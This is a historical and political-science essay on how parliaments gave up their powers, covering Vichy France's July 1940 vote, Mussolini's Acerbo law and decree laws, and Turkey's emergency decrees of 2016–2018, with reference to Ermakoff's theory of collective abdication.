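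A government can lower a threshold based on total membership by reducing the number of members counted. If Göring had applied his total of 566 to such a rule, the bill would have needed 378 votes. The Centre could still have blocked it, but the bill would have fallen only six votes short instead of 60. A government can shrink the total further by cancelling seats, by expelling deputies, as Italy's Fascists did in 1926, or by prosecuting them, as happened in Turkey after 2016. It gains much less from removing members if the law fixes the number of seats and includes vacant ones in the total.

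Requiring a majority of all members can also hurt a legislature that is trying to use a check. Under South Korea's martial-law clause, every member whom troops kept out in 2024 in effect counted as a no vote. A legislature is therefore safer if it counts all members when it votes to give up a check on force, and only those present when it votes to use one. Even then, soldiers who block the doors can prevent a quorum.

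### How much coercion explains

Coercion can explain at most the 104 yes votes from outside the coalition, and 86 of those members would have had to vote no to defeat the bill. The coalition's 340 members had their own reasons to support the Act. Brüning recalled that when leading members of the German National People's Party planned an amendment to protect civil liberties, 22 of their colleagues threatened to join the Nazis, and the plan collapsed. The 94 Social Democrats voted no in front of the same armed men, although the police had already arrested some of their colleagues.

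Letters home from members of the Catholic parties suggest a different kind of pressure. On 22 March Eugen Bolz, a Centre deputy, told his wife that the party's predicament would probably lead it to agree to what he called an outrageous act. Wiedemann, a BVP deputy, compared a yes vote to signing one's own death warrant, but he was sure that the new rulers would remove whatever stood in their way. On the morning of 23 March Kaas passed on to his colleagues Hitler's warning that the government would carry out its plans by other means if it did not get its two-thirds majority.

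This kind of threat works on people who believe that their refusal will change nothing and who still have something to save. The Centre had its schools, its civil servants and its own survival to bargain for. The Social Democrats had nothing comparable to gain, since Hitler had told Kaas that he meant to destroy the "Marxists". Kaas's pessimism was partly correct, because the exclusions had left his party unable to defeat the bill on its own. The French vote of July 1940 also raises the question of why members accept such bargains.

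## Why legislators consent: the French vote of July 1940

On 10 July 1940 the French National Assembly, a joint sitting of deputies and senators that could amend the constitution, voted by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain's government write a new one. Hitler's ministers had made sure of their two-thirds majority by keeping opponents out of the Reichstag. Pétain's ministers needed only a majority. Parliament had 907 members in 1939, and if the 338 who did not vote yes had all attended and voted no, the bill would still have passed by 231 votes. Most of the deputies had won their seats in 1936, in an election that brought a left-wing coalition to power, so it is not obvious why they agreed.

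### Defeat and the road to Vichy

Germany attacked France on 10 May 1940 and held much of the country six weeks later. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, resigned on 16 June because his cabinet could not agree on an armistice. President Albert Lebrun replaced him with Pétain, an 84-year-old hero of the First World War who wanted an armistice, and the new government signed one on 22 June. Pétain made Pierre Laval, a former prime minister, his deputy and let him speak to parliament on his behalf. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck write in *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* that Laval saw the defeat as a chance to replace the Republic with an authoritarian regime aligned with Germany and Italy.

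Losing the war did not oblige France to give up its parliament. In a column for VoxEU (2020), the same three economists point out that Belgium and the Netherlands, which Germany had also invaded, kept their institutions. They also cite the historian Robert Paxton, who thought Hitler mainly wanted a stable France that would keep paying for the German war effort.

On the night of 4 July the government summoned parliament to Vichy, a spa town with enough hotel rooms for ministers and officials. By 8 July fewer than 300 members had arrived, and many struggled to find anywhere to stay or work. The political parties had collapsed, and one senator wrote to his daughter that there were no parties any more. Members first received the text of the bill on 9 July, the day before the vote.

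About 670 members took part in the vote. Parliament had stripped most Communists of their seats after the German-Soviet pact of 1939. A school dossier, *80 parlementaires qui ont dit NON à Pétain* (2020), counts 846 members who still held seats, of whom 176 were absent. Some of the absent were prisoners of war or still in the army, and 27 had sailed for North Africa on the liner *Massilia* on 21 June to carry on the war from there. Those on board included Édouard Daladier, a former prime minister, and the former ministers Georges Mandel and Jean Zay.

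### The bill and the unread reply

The constitution of 1875 required each chamber to agree separately that a revision was needed before the two could meet as the National Assembly. Both agreed on 9 July, with only three deputies and one senator, Pierre de Chambrun, voting against.

The one-paragraph bill gave the government all powers to issue a new constitution of the "French State", in one or more acts under Pétain's authority and signature. The constitution had to guarantee the rights of work, family and fatherland. The nation would ratify it, and the assemblies it created would apply it. The bill set no deadlines and did not specify what the existing parliament would do in the meantime.

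Two groups had tried to change the plan. Thirty-eight senators who had fought in the First World War, led by Jean Taurines, would let Pétain draft a constitution only if parliamentary committees supervised him and the nation approved the result. The final text promised ratification by the nation but left out the supervision. A deputy named Vincent Badie gathered 27 signatures for a declaration that opposed dismantling the Republic. In *Commémoration du 10 juillet 1940*, a speech he gave as president of the National Assembly, Ferrand (2019) recalls that the signatories never got to read it out. Badie could only shout "Vive la République quand même!" (long live the Republic all the same).

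The members had reasons to be afraid. On 4 July, after a military parade at Clermont-Ferrand, about 70 kilometres from Vichy, the defence minister, General Maxime Weygand, told journalists that the country had to be cleansed of the people who had brought it to this point. Laval's supporters used the remark, and rumours of a military coup spread. On the day of the vote, military police surrounded the casino where the Assembly met. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, later recalled that members feared the fascist politician Jacques Doriot's street gangs, Weygand's soldiers and the Germans at Moulins.

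Members voted simultaneously, and the record of each ballot became public after the count. Lacroix and colleagues, who worked from the official gazette, give 569 votes for the bill, 80 against and 20 abstentions. Some accounts, including *10 July 1940* on the French government remembrance site Chemins de mémoire, give 570 in favour. The abstainers included the presidents of the two chambers, Jules Jeanneney of the Senate and Édouard Herriot of the Chamber of Deputies.

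### Adjourned until further notice

Pétain began to use the new power the next day. His second constitutional act, reprinted on the teaching page *Le régime de Vichy*, gave the head of state full governmental power, the right to legislate with his ministers and the right to appoint people to civil and military posts. It also made ministers answerable only to him and put the armed forces at his disposal. Parliament had lost control of lawmaking and the armed forces a day after approving a text that mentioned neither.

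The third act kept the Senate and the Chamber in existence until new assemblies replaced them, but adjourned both "until further notice". Henning explains in *La résistance légale des présidents des chambres* that this left Jeanneney and Herriot in office, with a staff, archives and salaries to administer. Herriot wanted to resign. Jeanneney persuaded him to stay, arguing that if they left, Laval's followers would take their seats, and that resigning would add a second mistake to their abstention.

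The presidents of the two chambers kept using their remaining powers for two years. When the foreign ministry announced in August 1940 that only the government could convene parliamentary committees, Jeanneney told senators that committees had always been free to meet between sessions. Only one chairman seems to have tried to call a meeting, and the chamber's own administrators rejected his summons as irregular. When a new political court demanded the records of secret sittings, the two presidents replied that only a vote of the chambers could release them, but gave way when the court threatened to seize the records. They obtained milder conditions for at least one imprisoned deputy. In August 1942 the regime dissolved their offices. Henning blames the failure partly on their misreading of the regime and partly on their refusal to break the law, which left them with no way to oppose a government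 that made the law.

The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1940) called the Assembly's vote "in effect a blank cheque" and expected a referendum to follow under a controlled press. Pétain never held one, although the law had promised that the nation would ratify the new constitution.

### Whether the Assembly had the power

A constitutional law of August 1884 barred any proposal to revise the republican form of government. If the Assembly authorized the end of the Republic on 10 July, it broke that rule. The wording of the 10 July law offers only a weak defence. The law gave its powers to "the Government of the Republic" and did not mention abolishing the Republic, so a defender could argue that the vote was valid and that Pétain exceeded it the next day when his acts dropped the Republic. But Taurines reported that Laval had told members at meetings before the vote that France would align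 itself with the totalitarian states, so they could hardly have thought that the Republic was safe.

Another objection would stand even without the 1884 rule. The constitution gave the Assembly the power to revise it, and a body arguably cannot pass on a power it holds from a constitution. On 10 July the Assembly gave a cabinet the power to write a new constitution instead of adopting one itself.

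Nobody in July 1940 could enforce either objection. French courts did not review whether laws were constitutional, so the 1884 rule could protect the Republic only if the members voting on the bill chose to apply it.

Charles de Gaulle's provisional government settled the question four years later, when the Allied landings had given it territory to govern. The Gouvernement provisoire de la République française's *Ordonnance du 9 août 1944 relative au rétablissement de la légalité républicaine* (1944) declared that the Republic had never ceased to exist in law. It voided all constitutional, legislative and regulatory acts issued on the French mainland after 16 June 1940, though each nullity had to be expressly declared. It then named as void the law of 10 July, which it called the "so-called constitutional law", along with Pétain's constitutional acts, the special courts, the laws on forced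 labour for the enemy and all discrimination against Jews. Everything it did not name stayed provisionally in force, because four years of ordinary administration could not easily be undone.

Choosing 16 June let the government treat Pétain's whole rule as illegal without having to prove the vote was flawed. But Lebrun had appointed Pétain in the normal way, and Henning cites a continuing dispute among jurists over whether legality ended on 16 June or on 10 July. Lochak (2017) writes in *L'œuvre législative de Vichy, d'hier à aujourd'hui* that French lawyers and historians long thought of the Vichy years as a parenthesis that opened on 16 June and closed with the ordinance. That view largely leaves out the 569 legislators who voted yes.

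### Fear, error and sympathy

In *Ruling Oneself Out*, the sociologist Ermakoff (2008) focuses on those people. He compares the French vote with the Centre Party's support for Hitler's Enabling Act and calls both collective abdications, meaning that a group decides to surrender its power and to make the surrender legitimate. He argues that the three usual explanations are incomplete or misleading, and gives his reasons, mostly from the German case, in *Abdication and political collapse*, an essay for the online encyclopedia Politika.

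Ermakoff disputes the usual first explanation, that legislators are coerced by threats or by circumstances that seem to leave no choice. He points out that the Social Democrats voted no in March 1933 although they ran greater risks than the Centre. He rejects the idea that they had nothing left to lose, because some of them saw abstention as a way to reach an accommodation with the regime. The effect of a threat depends on how people interpret it, and a group that sees it as an attack on its integrity may resist harder.

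The French vote supports part of this. Eighty members defied the same rumours and the same police, and the danger was real. By Ferrand's count, seven of them later died for their opposition, two by assassination and five after deportation to Germany. But, as in the German case, their defiance shows little about how fear affected the others. *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (Adut 2010), a critical evaluation of the book, raised this problem. By Ermakoff's summary, it argued that members widely expected retaliation in July 1940, and that the book should not play down opportunism either. The objection has force, because coercion may have weighed more in the French case than in the German one. The Social Democrats had a working party behind them, while at Vichy a frightened member faced the choice more or less alone.

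Participants often preferred to explain their consent as a miscalculation. Oskar Farny, a Centre deputy, wrote on his denazification form after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known what Hitler would do. Politika's essay counters with evidence of what the party knew at the time. In February 1933 the Centre's Eugen Bolz publicly attacked the Nazi idea that the state may do anything. In early March a confidential memo to party officials described the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Ermakoff adds that self-deception is harder when people know the stakes are high, because they look for information, and when they must vote in public, because they know others will hold them to account. He suggests that self-deception usually comes afterwards, when people who have already agreed look for good reasons.

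The French evidence is less clear. Members knew what Laval wanted, and on 8 July the newspaper *Le Matin* wrote that the bill would be an actual revolution in French history. Yet Jeanneney and Herriot felt betrayed when they read Pétain's first acts on 12 July. Herriot's account comes from a book he published in 1950, when he had every reason to claim he had been deceived. Jeanneney's comes from his political journal. Both men had abstained, so their surprise shows little about why others voted yes, but it suggests that even experienced parliamentarians who knew Laval's aims had misjudged how quickly and completely he would achieve them.

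The remaining explanation is sympathy for the other side, in which case the Centre would have given way because it had never been firmly committed to parliamentary democracy. Ermakoff answers that people who welcome losing their power do not agonize over it. Brüning told his colleagues on the morning of the German vote that nobody had ever asked anything so monstrous of a parliament, and Friedrich Dessauer, another Centre deputy, later wrote that it was one of the hardest decisions of his life. In France, only 18 members signed a declaration for a "new authoritarian order". VoxEU's column reports that some members wept, and that others who voted for the bill were already taking steps towards what became the resistance.

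### Watching one another

Ermakoff begins by observing that most members of a threatened group do not know what to do. A few opportunists will go over to the other side because they expect to gain from it, and a few members will refuse whatever happens. The rest wait for a sign of what their colleagues will do, because they do not want to stand alone.

Before the 1933 vote, Kaas told the Centre's deputies that nobody could bear the responsibility of an isolated vote, so the vote had to be "depersonalized". Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth spoke against the bill in that meeting, but no Centre member voted against it in the chamber.

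A group can reach a common position in several ways. Some members may commit themselves publicly, leading others to follow one by one. Where nobody has committed, members may sound each other out in private, which Ermakoff calls local knowledge, or guess how everybody will react to an event they have all witnessed, which he calls tacit alignment.

The first of these follows a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a party of ten, one member might vote no whatever happens, the next only if at least one colleague does, the next only if at least two do, and so on to the tenth. All ten would then vote no. If the first member were abroad, the other nine would have the same convictions, but none would vote no because each would be waiting for at least one other.

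This makes the absence of the 27 members aboard the *Massilia* more important than their number suggests. Their votes alone could not have changed the result, but the group included well-known opponents of the armistice whose example others might have followed. Jeanneney and Herriot, whose offices gave them the most authority over their colleagues, abstained. When Badie's group, also 27 members, could not read its declaration, the Assembly lost the chance to learn that the group existed. All members voted at the same moment, so hesitant ones had to guess how others would vote. An open debate is unlikely to have defeated the bill, given its majority of nearly 500, but it would probably have produced more than 80 votes against.

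Ermakoff's essay for Politika also applies the theory to the night of 4 August 1789, when French nobles and clergy gave up their feudal privileges in one sitting. Observers described a kind of delirium. Ermakoff found that the nobles met the first attacks on feudal abuses with indignation, and then with hesitation. The enthusiasm began only after the duc de Châtelet publicly renounced his own rights. His statement tipped an uncertain group towards giving up its privileges, and a public statement at Vichy might have tipped the Assembly towards keeping its powers.

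### Testing the theory

Ermakoff analysed the recorded votes of 670 French members statistically, comparing deputies with senators, left with right, and members from occupied districts with the others. To check whether pacifism explained yes votes among Socialists, he used the positions 122 of their deputies had taken at a party congress in December 1938. He also examined how Centre Party members' leanings in the party's meeting related to their class, occupation and district. He coded 223 testimonies for whether witnesses mentioned the public stance of prominent colleagues and which kind of alignment they described. An appendix to the book sets out the decision problem as a formal model.

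Testimonies are weak evidence for this theory, because a member who regretted a yes vote had a motive to spread the blame by saying he had followed others. The recorded votes do not have this defect, but they don't show whom members were watching.

A study by the three economists from the VoxEU column, done for a different purpose, gives the theory some independent support. They collected the biographies of the members who voted and looked for what set apart the 80 who voted no. On average, about 12 per cent of members voted no, but members from political families whose founder had defended democracy were 9.6 to 15.1 percentage points more likely to do so than other members. Within this group, those who had spent less time in parliament and more in local politics were the most likely to refuse, as one would expect if pressure to conform came from colleagues. The economists think the effect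 could be causal, but a family tradition cannot be assigned at random. Their earlier draft also counted only 66 such members in the whole parliament, so on those numbers the effect comes to ten votes at most.

Geography may also have mattered. Ferrand noted with pride that seven of the 80 came from Finistère, his own department in Brittany. The seven included Socialists and Christian Democrats. They may have trusted and consulted one another, as Ermakoff's idea of local knowledge would suggest, or answered to voters who disliked Pétain's plans.

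In *Motives and Alignments*, Ermakoff (2010) groups his critics' objections into three. They concern the motives of people who decide under great uncertainty, the links between his argument and models of organizations, and how much his theory can explain when its processes have no fixed outcome. He grants that nobody can explain decisions without going into motives. The third objection, which Hall (2010) raises in *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality*, is the hardest to answer. If hesitant members follow whatever course seems to be prevailing, the theory explains why they end up agreeing, but not why they agree to surrender.

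Ermakoff treats this openness as a finding, since he holds that a group's abdication is never certain beforehand, however great the pressure. That is a reasonable position for a historian, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because the theory is compatible with both surrender and refusal. The surrender at Vichy has a more ordinary explanation. VoxEU's column argues that Laval's manoeuvres gave uncertain members something to converge on. Laval had a bill and the backing of a national hero, while his opponents could not read out their declaration. Whoever controls what an uncertain assembly hears before it votes has a good chance of deciding the result.

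## Decree power in stages: Italy, 1922–1926

Italy's parliament gave away its powers over four years, whereas the French Assembly did so in one day. Most of the Italian votes were on matters that sounded limited, such as taxes, an electoral rule or the procedure for decrees. Benito Mussolini became prime minister of a coalition government at the end of October 1922. His Fascist party had won 35 seats in 1921, about 7 per cent of the Chamber of Deputies, so until 1924 other parties supplied most of the votes for his proposals. He never needed a two-thirds majority, because an ordinary law could override the constitution of 1848, the Statuto.

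### Full powers and a party army

Before the confidence vote of November 1922, Mussolini asked King Victor Emmanuel III for a blank decree dissolving the Chamber, which he could use to persuade hesitant deputies. The king refused (Gianfrancesco 2008, *Parlamento e regolamenti parlamentari in epoca fascista*). The government won the vote anyway and soon presented a bill for full powers. Vincenzo Tangorra, the treasury minister who introduced it, belonged to the Popular Party, the Catholic party founded by the priest Luigi Sturzo.

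The law of December 1922 let the cabinet reorganize taxation and the public administration by decree for one year. Gianfrancesco describes the delegation as very broad, since it covered the dismissal of officials and the reform of the courts. The Liberals and the Popular Party had ministers in the cabinet, and many Liberals expected that governing would moderate the Fascists. The Chamber could still bring the government down at any time, and the powers would lapse on their own, but their expiry would not restore dismissed officials to their posts.

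Mussolini had hoped to include the electoral system in this law. When that failed, he tried to change it by royal decree. According to Sabbatucci's *Il ‘suicidio’ della classe dirigente liberale* (1989), the king refused both times. The king, not the Chamber, therefore kept the electoral system, the most dangerous subject, out of the delegation.

In early 1923 the government turned the Fascist party's armed squads into a state force, the Voluntary Militia for National Security, by decree, so deputies had no bill to reject beforehand. The historian Federico Chabod, whom Gianfrancesco cites, considered the militia the most characteristic feature of the dictatorship. A later government could have disbanded it with another decree, but only if the militia obeyed or the army made it obey. In the summer of 1923 a Republican deputy, Chiesa, asked for the militia to be demobilized during elections.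 Sabbatucci finds Chiesa's proposals confused and mostly beside the point, but this one dealt with the men who could intimidate voters.

### The Acerbo law

The king was unwilling to help, so Mussolini had to take his electoral reform through parliament. Giacomo Acerbo, a junior minister, drafted the bill. The list with the most votes nationwide would receive 356 of the 535 seats, or two thirds, provided it won more than 25 per cent of the vote. The other lists would share the remaining 179 seats in proportion to their votes.

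A committee amendment made the bill worse by removing voters' say over which of the winning list's candidates became deputies. The government's draft let each list name candidates for up to five sixths of the seats, more than the winner would receive, so voters could have decided whom to leave out. The committee lowered the limit to two thirds to guarantee seats for the minority. The winning list then had exactly as many candidates as seats, so whoever drew up the list chose the deputies. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* had already warned that such a Chamber would be appointed by decree more than elected.

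Mussolini could probably have won over the Popular Party by raising the threshold to 40 per cent. Sabbatucci thinks he refused because the Fascists would then have needed Liberal allies on their list to reach it. At 25 per cent they could win alone, or claim they could, and dictate terms to everyone else. La Civiltà Cattolica's *La legge elettorale fascista del 1923* agrees that the Fascists were sure of reaching 25 per cent alone.

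The committee approved the bill by ten votes to eight. Three of the ten were Fascists. The other seven were Liberals, conservatives and their allies, including the former prime ministers Giovanni Giolitti, Vittorio Emanuele Orlando and Antonio Salandra. None of the seven liked the bill. Orlando had publicly called it a laboratory experiment, and Salandra said he would vote for it as a political act of confidence in the government. The president of the Chamber had given one committee member each to the two Socialist parties, which together held nearly 120 seats, while two pro-government groups of about 40 seats had two each. Sabbatucci is certain that a proportionate committee would have rejected the bill.

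The bill's supporters were a minority on paper in the full Chamber, so the outcome depended on the Popular Party. Fascist squads attacked Catholic organizations, and rumours spread that the militia would storm parliament if the bill failed. Sturzo, the bill's firmest opponent in the party, resigned in early July under pressure from both the Vatican and the Fascists. When the debate opened on 10 July, armed squad members sat in the public galleries.

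On 15 July Mussolini gave a speech in which he repeatedly promised that Fascism would keep to elections and the law, but he conceded nothing on the bill. The Popular deputies had announced that they would vote against the bill's principle. They met immediately after the speech and decided, by a show of hands of 41 to 39, to abstain instead. Stefano Cavazzoni, the leader of the party's pro-Fascist wing, counted the hands. He and eight others then voted for the bill.

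| Vote on the Acerbo bill | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber, 15 July 1923: confidence in the government | 303 | 140 |
| Chamber, 15 July: principle of the bill | 235 | 139 |
| Chamber, 20 July: the seat rule, as a matter of confidence | 178 | 157 |
| Chamber, 21 July: whole bill, secret ballot | 223 | 123 |
| Senate, 14 November: whole bill, secret ballot | 165 | 41 |

Sabbatucci calls the vote on the bill's principle an overwhelming victory, but 77 deputies abstained. If they had all voted no, along with Cavazzoni's nine and Falcioni, a deputy who had opposed the bill in committee, it would have failed by 226 votes to 225.

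The vote on the seat rule was the opponents' best remaining chance. Ivanoe Bonomi, another former prime minister, had proposed a threshold of one third, and a large majority nominally supported his proposal. Mussolini made the original rule a matter of confidence and won by 21 votes because so many opponents were absent. Almost 200 deputies missed the final ballot, only about 50 of them because they were ill or on leave, and some declared opponents evidently voted yes in secret. Filippo Turati, the leader of the moderate Socialists, blamed a "fear of winning", since a defeat for the government would have brought Fascist reprisals.

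Some Liberals also acted out of fear, as a former Liberal minister admitted to Turati. Others wanted to end proportional representation, which had cost them seats. Gaetano Mosca, a political theorist and senator, attacked the fixed list in the Senate but voted for the bill because he thought the existing system was worse. Sabbatucci gives most weight to the belief that Fascism would settle into a somewhat more authoritarian version of the old order. Nobody had yet seen a regime like the one that followed, and he suspects that even Mussolini had not imagined it.

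The Chamber that passed the law could still have repealed it until the king dissolved that Chamber for new elections. Five Fascists then drew up the government's list. The Liberals and other allies had held about three times as many seats as the Fascists, but they received just over 100 of the list's 356 places.

On 6 April 1924 the government's main list won 60.1 per cent of the vote, and a second government list won 4.8 per cent. Together they took 374 seats, a gain of fewer than 30 over strict proportionality. Violence and fraud inflated the government's vote, especially in the countryside; in Milan the main list won only 38.4 per cent. The law had most of its effect before polling day, because the promise of two thirds of the seats drew prominent Liberals onto a list that the Fascists controlled.

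### Matteotti and the boycott

On 29 May the new Chamber weakened itself by passing a motion by the Fascist deputy Dino Grandi that repealed the procedural reforms of 1920. The repeal abolished its permanent committees and, as Gianfrancesco points out, ended the right of a majority of deputies, or of five committees, to convene it. Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy, objected that the motion abolished one set of rules without replacing it. The next day he denounced the conduct of the election. In June a group of Fascists abducted and murdered him.

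Most of the opposition left the Chamber in protest, in what became known as the Aventine secession, after the hill to which the plebeians of ancient Rome had withdrawn. The opposition held fewer than 150 of the 535 seats, and the government's 374 deputies could meet any ordinary quorum alone. The walk-out therefore could not block votes, unlike the one Göring later feared in Berlin. It could succeed only by persuading the king to dismiss Mussolini.

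Sabbatucci thinks this was asking too much of the king, because Mussolini now had a majority in parliament. If the Chamber had rejected the Acerbo law a year earlier, the king would have faced a government that parliament had defeated. The historian Gaetano Salvemini predicted in his diary in June 1923 that in that case the king would refuse to dissolve the Chamber, and the squads would end up fighting the regular army.

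In June 1925 the majority changed the Chamber's rules again. A quorum count now required a request from thirty deputies instead of ten, the government could veto most amendments that increased spending, and a new procedure could force a final vote after long debates. But the government had to drop some of its proposals, and the old procedures for questioning ministers survived. If critics inside the Chamber could still win such concessions, the boycotting deputies had given up some influence as well as a platform.

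But attending was dangerous. At the first sitting in 1924, the Socialist Giuseppe Emanuele Modigliani complained that government deputies had surrounded the opposition's benches. Matteotti was killed after speaking out. When some of the boycotters tried to return in January 1926, for a sitting in memory of the queen mother, Fascist deputies kept them out by force. Renzo De Felice, Mussolini's biographer, judged the attempt so naive that it was almost a provocation.

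The boycott probably hurt the opposition on balance, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome. The absences of July 1923 did more damage, because opponents of the Acerbo law then had enough votes to defeat it.

### Legislating without parliament

The law of 24 December 1925 made the head of government answerable to the king alone, so the Chamber could no longer remove him by a vote. Its sixth article barred either house from putting anything on its agenda without his consent. If a house rejected a bill, he could also require it to vote again after three months, without debate if the bill was unchanged, or send the bill to the other house anyway.

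Alfredo Rocco, the justice minister, defended the law by describing the executive as the state's permanent power and parliament as its helper. He compared the new head of government to the British prime minister. Mosca, who had voted for the Acerbo law, challenged the comparison in the Senate, and Rocco conceded that the system matched no existing model.

This law made the earlier ones much harder to undo, because a deputy who wanted to repeal any of them now needed Mussolini's permission to raise the subject. The constitutional lawyer Costantino Mortati argued in 1931 that the agenda rule did not cover strictly parliamentary matters or amendments, and that courts could review its use. Gianfrancesco admires the argument but concludes that parliament was no longer the executive's equal.

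Law 100, of 31 January 1926, addressed the long-standing problem of governments issuing decree-laws, which had the force of statutes although the Statuto did not mention them (Benvenuti 2013, *Alle origini dei decreti legge*). In June 1923 senators debated a bill under which such a decree would lapse if the government missed the deadline for submitting it to the Chamber (Senato del Regno 1923, *Tornata del 15 giugno 1923*). Law 100 gave the government two years to obtain parliament's approval, and a decree that parliament rejected lost its force only from the date of rejection.

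Rocco argued that the old disorder had already reduced the two houses to registering decrees. He told the Senate that the rules on decree-laws were the less important half of the bill (Senato del Regno, *Tornata del 14 dicembre 1925*, 1925). The other half let the government regulate certain matters, including the organization of public offices, by royal decree even where a statute already covered them. The armed forces were a partial exception, because the king kept his own authority over them.

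Parliament also gave up control of police law, passing a law on 31 December 1925 that allowed the government to amend the public security laws itself. The government used this power on 6 November 1926 to issue a new police code, which the Gazzetta Ufficiale (1926) published two days later. The code let prefects, the government's officials in the provinces, dissolve any association that acted against the "national order", which in practice meant every party except the Fascists.

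On 9 November the Chamber expelled the opposition deputies by 332 votes to 10, on a motion by Augusto Turati, the Fascist party secretary. The Chamber's rules did not provide for expulsion. For ten months only force had kept the boycotters out, and the vote made their exclusion a formal parliamentary decision. Later that month the Chamber approved a special political court and the return of the death penalty in one day. Mussolini left out a clause applying the death penalty to earlier acts because he expected senators and some deputies to object. Parliament could still embarrass him, but no organized opposition remained in the Chamber to propose taking back the powers it had given up.

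### When the process became irreversible

Sabbatucci dates the decisive moment to July 1923. He argues that a return to normal constitutional government was still possible after the march on Rome, but that the legal means of resistance were nearly gone by the time of Matteotti's murder. Frontini, a Socialist deputy, made a similar judgement during the debate, comparing the bill to the night of 4 August 1789.

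Gianfrancesco also treats the Acerbo law as the first real turning point, but he places the constitutional break in the laws of December 1925 and January 1926. Many accounts choose 3 January 1925, when Mussolini told the Chamber that he took responsibility for what had happened. Gianfrancesco thinks that date is too early, because the rules adopted five months later still kept some of the old safeguards. The jurist Giacomo Perticone thought that constitutional continuity ended before any of these votes, with the first large-scale use of force outside public authority.

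Lanchester (2017) stresses that the regime changed the constitution gradually. He quotes the philosopher Marcel Gauchet's view that the surviving institutions, though weakened, still restrained the regime considerably.

These dates mark different stages in parliament's loss of power. Mussolini's opponents had enough seats to stop him until the April 1924 election, and the Chamber kept the procedural right to remove him until December 1925. Sabbatucci's date of July 1923 is the most convincing for when parliament lost its own ability to resist, because that was the last time it could have preserved that ability by voting down a measure. His claim that a defeat would have forced the king to act is less certain. The king had refused Mussolini's requests for a blank dissolution and an electoral decree, but he had also appointed him under the threat of the march on Rome.

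None of these dates was final for the regime as a whole. The 1925 law had left the head of government answerable only to the king, who dismissed him in July 1943, when Italy was losing the war.

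## Using decree power to reorganize the army and police: Turkey, 2016–2018

Turkey's constitution already allowed the cabinet to issue decrees with the force of law once parliament approved a state of emergency, whereas Italy's parliament had to pass new laws before Mussolini could legislate without it. In the summer of 2016 the cabinet used such decrees to reorganize the army, the coast guard and the gendarmerie, the armed force that polices the countryside. Parliament did not vote on any of these decrees until October.

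### The coup attempt and the vote

On 15 July 2016 a group of officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. They bombed parliament, blocked roads and bridges, seized a television station and used heavy weapons against those who resisted. Loyal troops and civilians defeated them within hours. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) puts the dead at more than 200. The commission advises the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organization, on constitutional law.

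The government blamed the coup attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States, whose movement ran schools, charities and businesses. It said they had infiltrated the army, the police and the courts. Gülen denied any involvement.

On 20 July the government declared a 90-day state of emergency, and parliament broke off its summer recess to approve it. The declaration did not name the danger or describe the measures to come, and parliament added no limits of its own. The government extended the emergency in October, again with parliament's approval. According to Ulgen Adadag's *L'état d'urgence et la Cour Constitutionnelle Turque* (2019), the emergency lasted until 18 July 2018 after seven extensions.

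### The rules on emergency decrees

In normal times the Turkish cabinet could issue decree-laws only on subjects specified in an enabling act. During an emergency it needed no such act, but the constitution limited its decrees to "matters necessitated by the state of emergency". A decree lapsed unless the cabinet submitted it to parliament on the day of publication. Parliament's own rules then required a debate and a decision within 30 days. If the committees had not finished within 20 days, the speaker was to send the decree to the full house.

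The constitution also referred to a 1983 law that listed the measures a government could take in an emergency. The list did not include dismissing public servants, and it let the authorities suspend an association for up to three months but not dissolve it. The government argued that its decrees had the same rank as the 1983 law and could therefore go beyond it. The Venice Commission replied that this would make the constitution's reference to the law pointless.

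The constitution also had unamendable clauses defining Turkey as a democratic republic under the rule of law. The commission thought it self-evident that these still applied in an emergency. It argued that without such limits the constitution would contain "a mechanism of self-destruction".

### How long parliament took

Decree 667, the first of the series, took effect on 23 July, and parliament approved it with minor amendments 87 days later, on 18 October. The cabinet published Decree 668, on the gendarmerie and the coast guard, on 27 July. It became ordinary law 104 days later, on 8 November, as *6755 Sayili Kanun* (2016), or Law 6755. Parliament approved Decree 669, on the armed forces, the same week. It had still not debated several other decrees when the Venice Commission reported in December.

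The government argued that the 30 days began only when parliament returned from its recess on 1 October. Even by that count, parliament met the deadline only for the first decree. The president or the speaker could have recalled the deputies earlier, as the approval of the emergency had shown. The commission did not know why neither did so, and it considered the decrees much more important in practice than the declaration of emergency.

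A decree lapsed if the cabinet failed to submit it on time or if parliament rejected it, but it stayed in force if parliament missed the deadline to vote, so delay did not hurt the government. By November, rejecting Decree 669 would have meant reopening military schools whose cadets the cabinet had already ordered into civilian schools.

### Gendarmerie and coast guard

The gendarmerie and coast guard already answered to the interior ministry for their policing duties, but the gendarmerie answered to the General Staff, the military's high command, for its military ones. Decree 668 put both forces fully under the ministry. According to the official translation in the Venice Commission's *Emergency Decree Laws of July* (2016), the ministry now decided where gendarmerie units were stationed and how many posts they had, and it appointed all but the most senior commanders. It could temporarily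 move people and weapons between the gendarmerie, the coast guard and the national police, or give a whole province to either the police or the gendarmerie.

The General Staff kept a say only over the units that would join the armed forces in war, mobilization or martial law. It needed the interior minister's agreement to use gendarmes for a military task. Officers' careers now depended on the interior ministry and its provincial governors, who represent the central government. The governors decided where gendarmerie officers served within a province and wrote yearly reports on the regional coast guard commanders, which counted towards promotion.

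### Force commanders and military courts

Before the coup attempt, the army did not answer to the defence ministry (NPR, 2016). Decree 669, published on 31 July, put the commanders of the army, navy and air force under the defence minister. It also let the president and the prime minister give these commanders direct orders. According to the reporters Kasap and Unlu Ozen, commanders had to carry out such orders at once, without approval from any other authority. On its face, this allowed the president to bypass the chief of the General Staff.

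The decree also changed who decided promotions. It cut the number of military members on the Supreme Military Council, which rules on the promotion and retirement of senior officers, from 12 to four. The council now had ten civilian members, according to DW. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the defence minister replaced the deputy chief of the General Staff as the council's secretary general.

The defence ministry also gained power over military justice. Decree 668 let it set up and abolish military courts after consulting the force commands. Decree 669 made a panel led by the ministry's top official, with two judges chosen by the minister, responsible for disciplining military judges, and set aside the judges' safeguards against transfer during the emergency.

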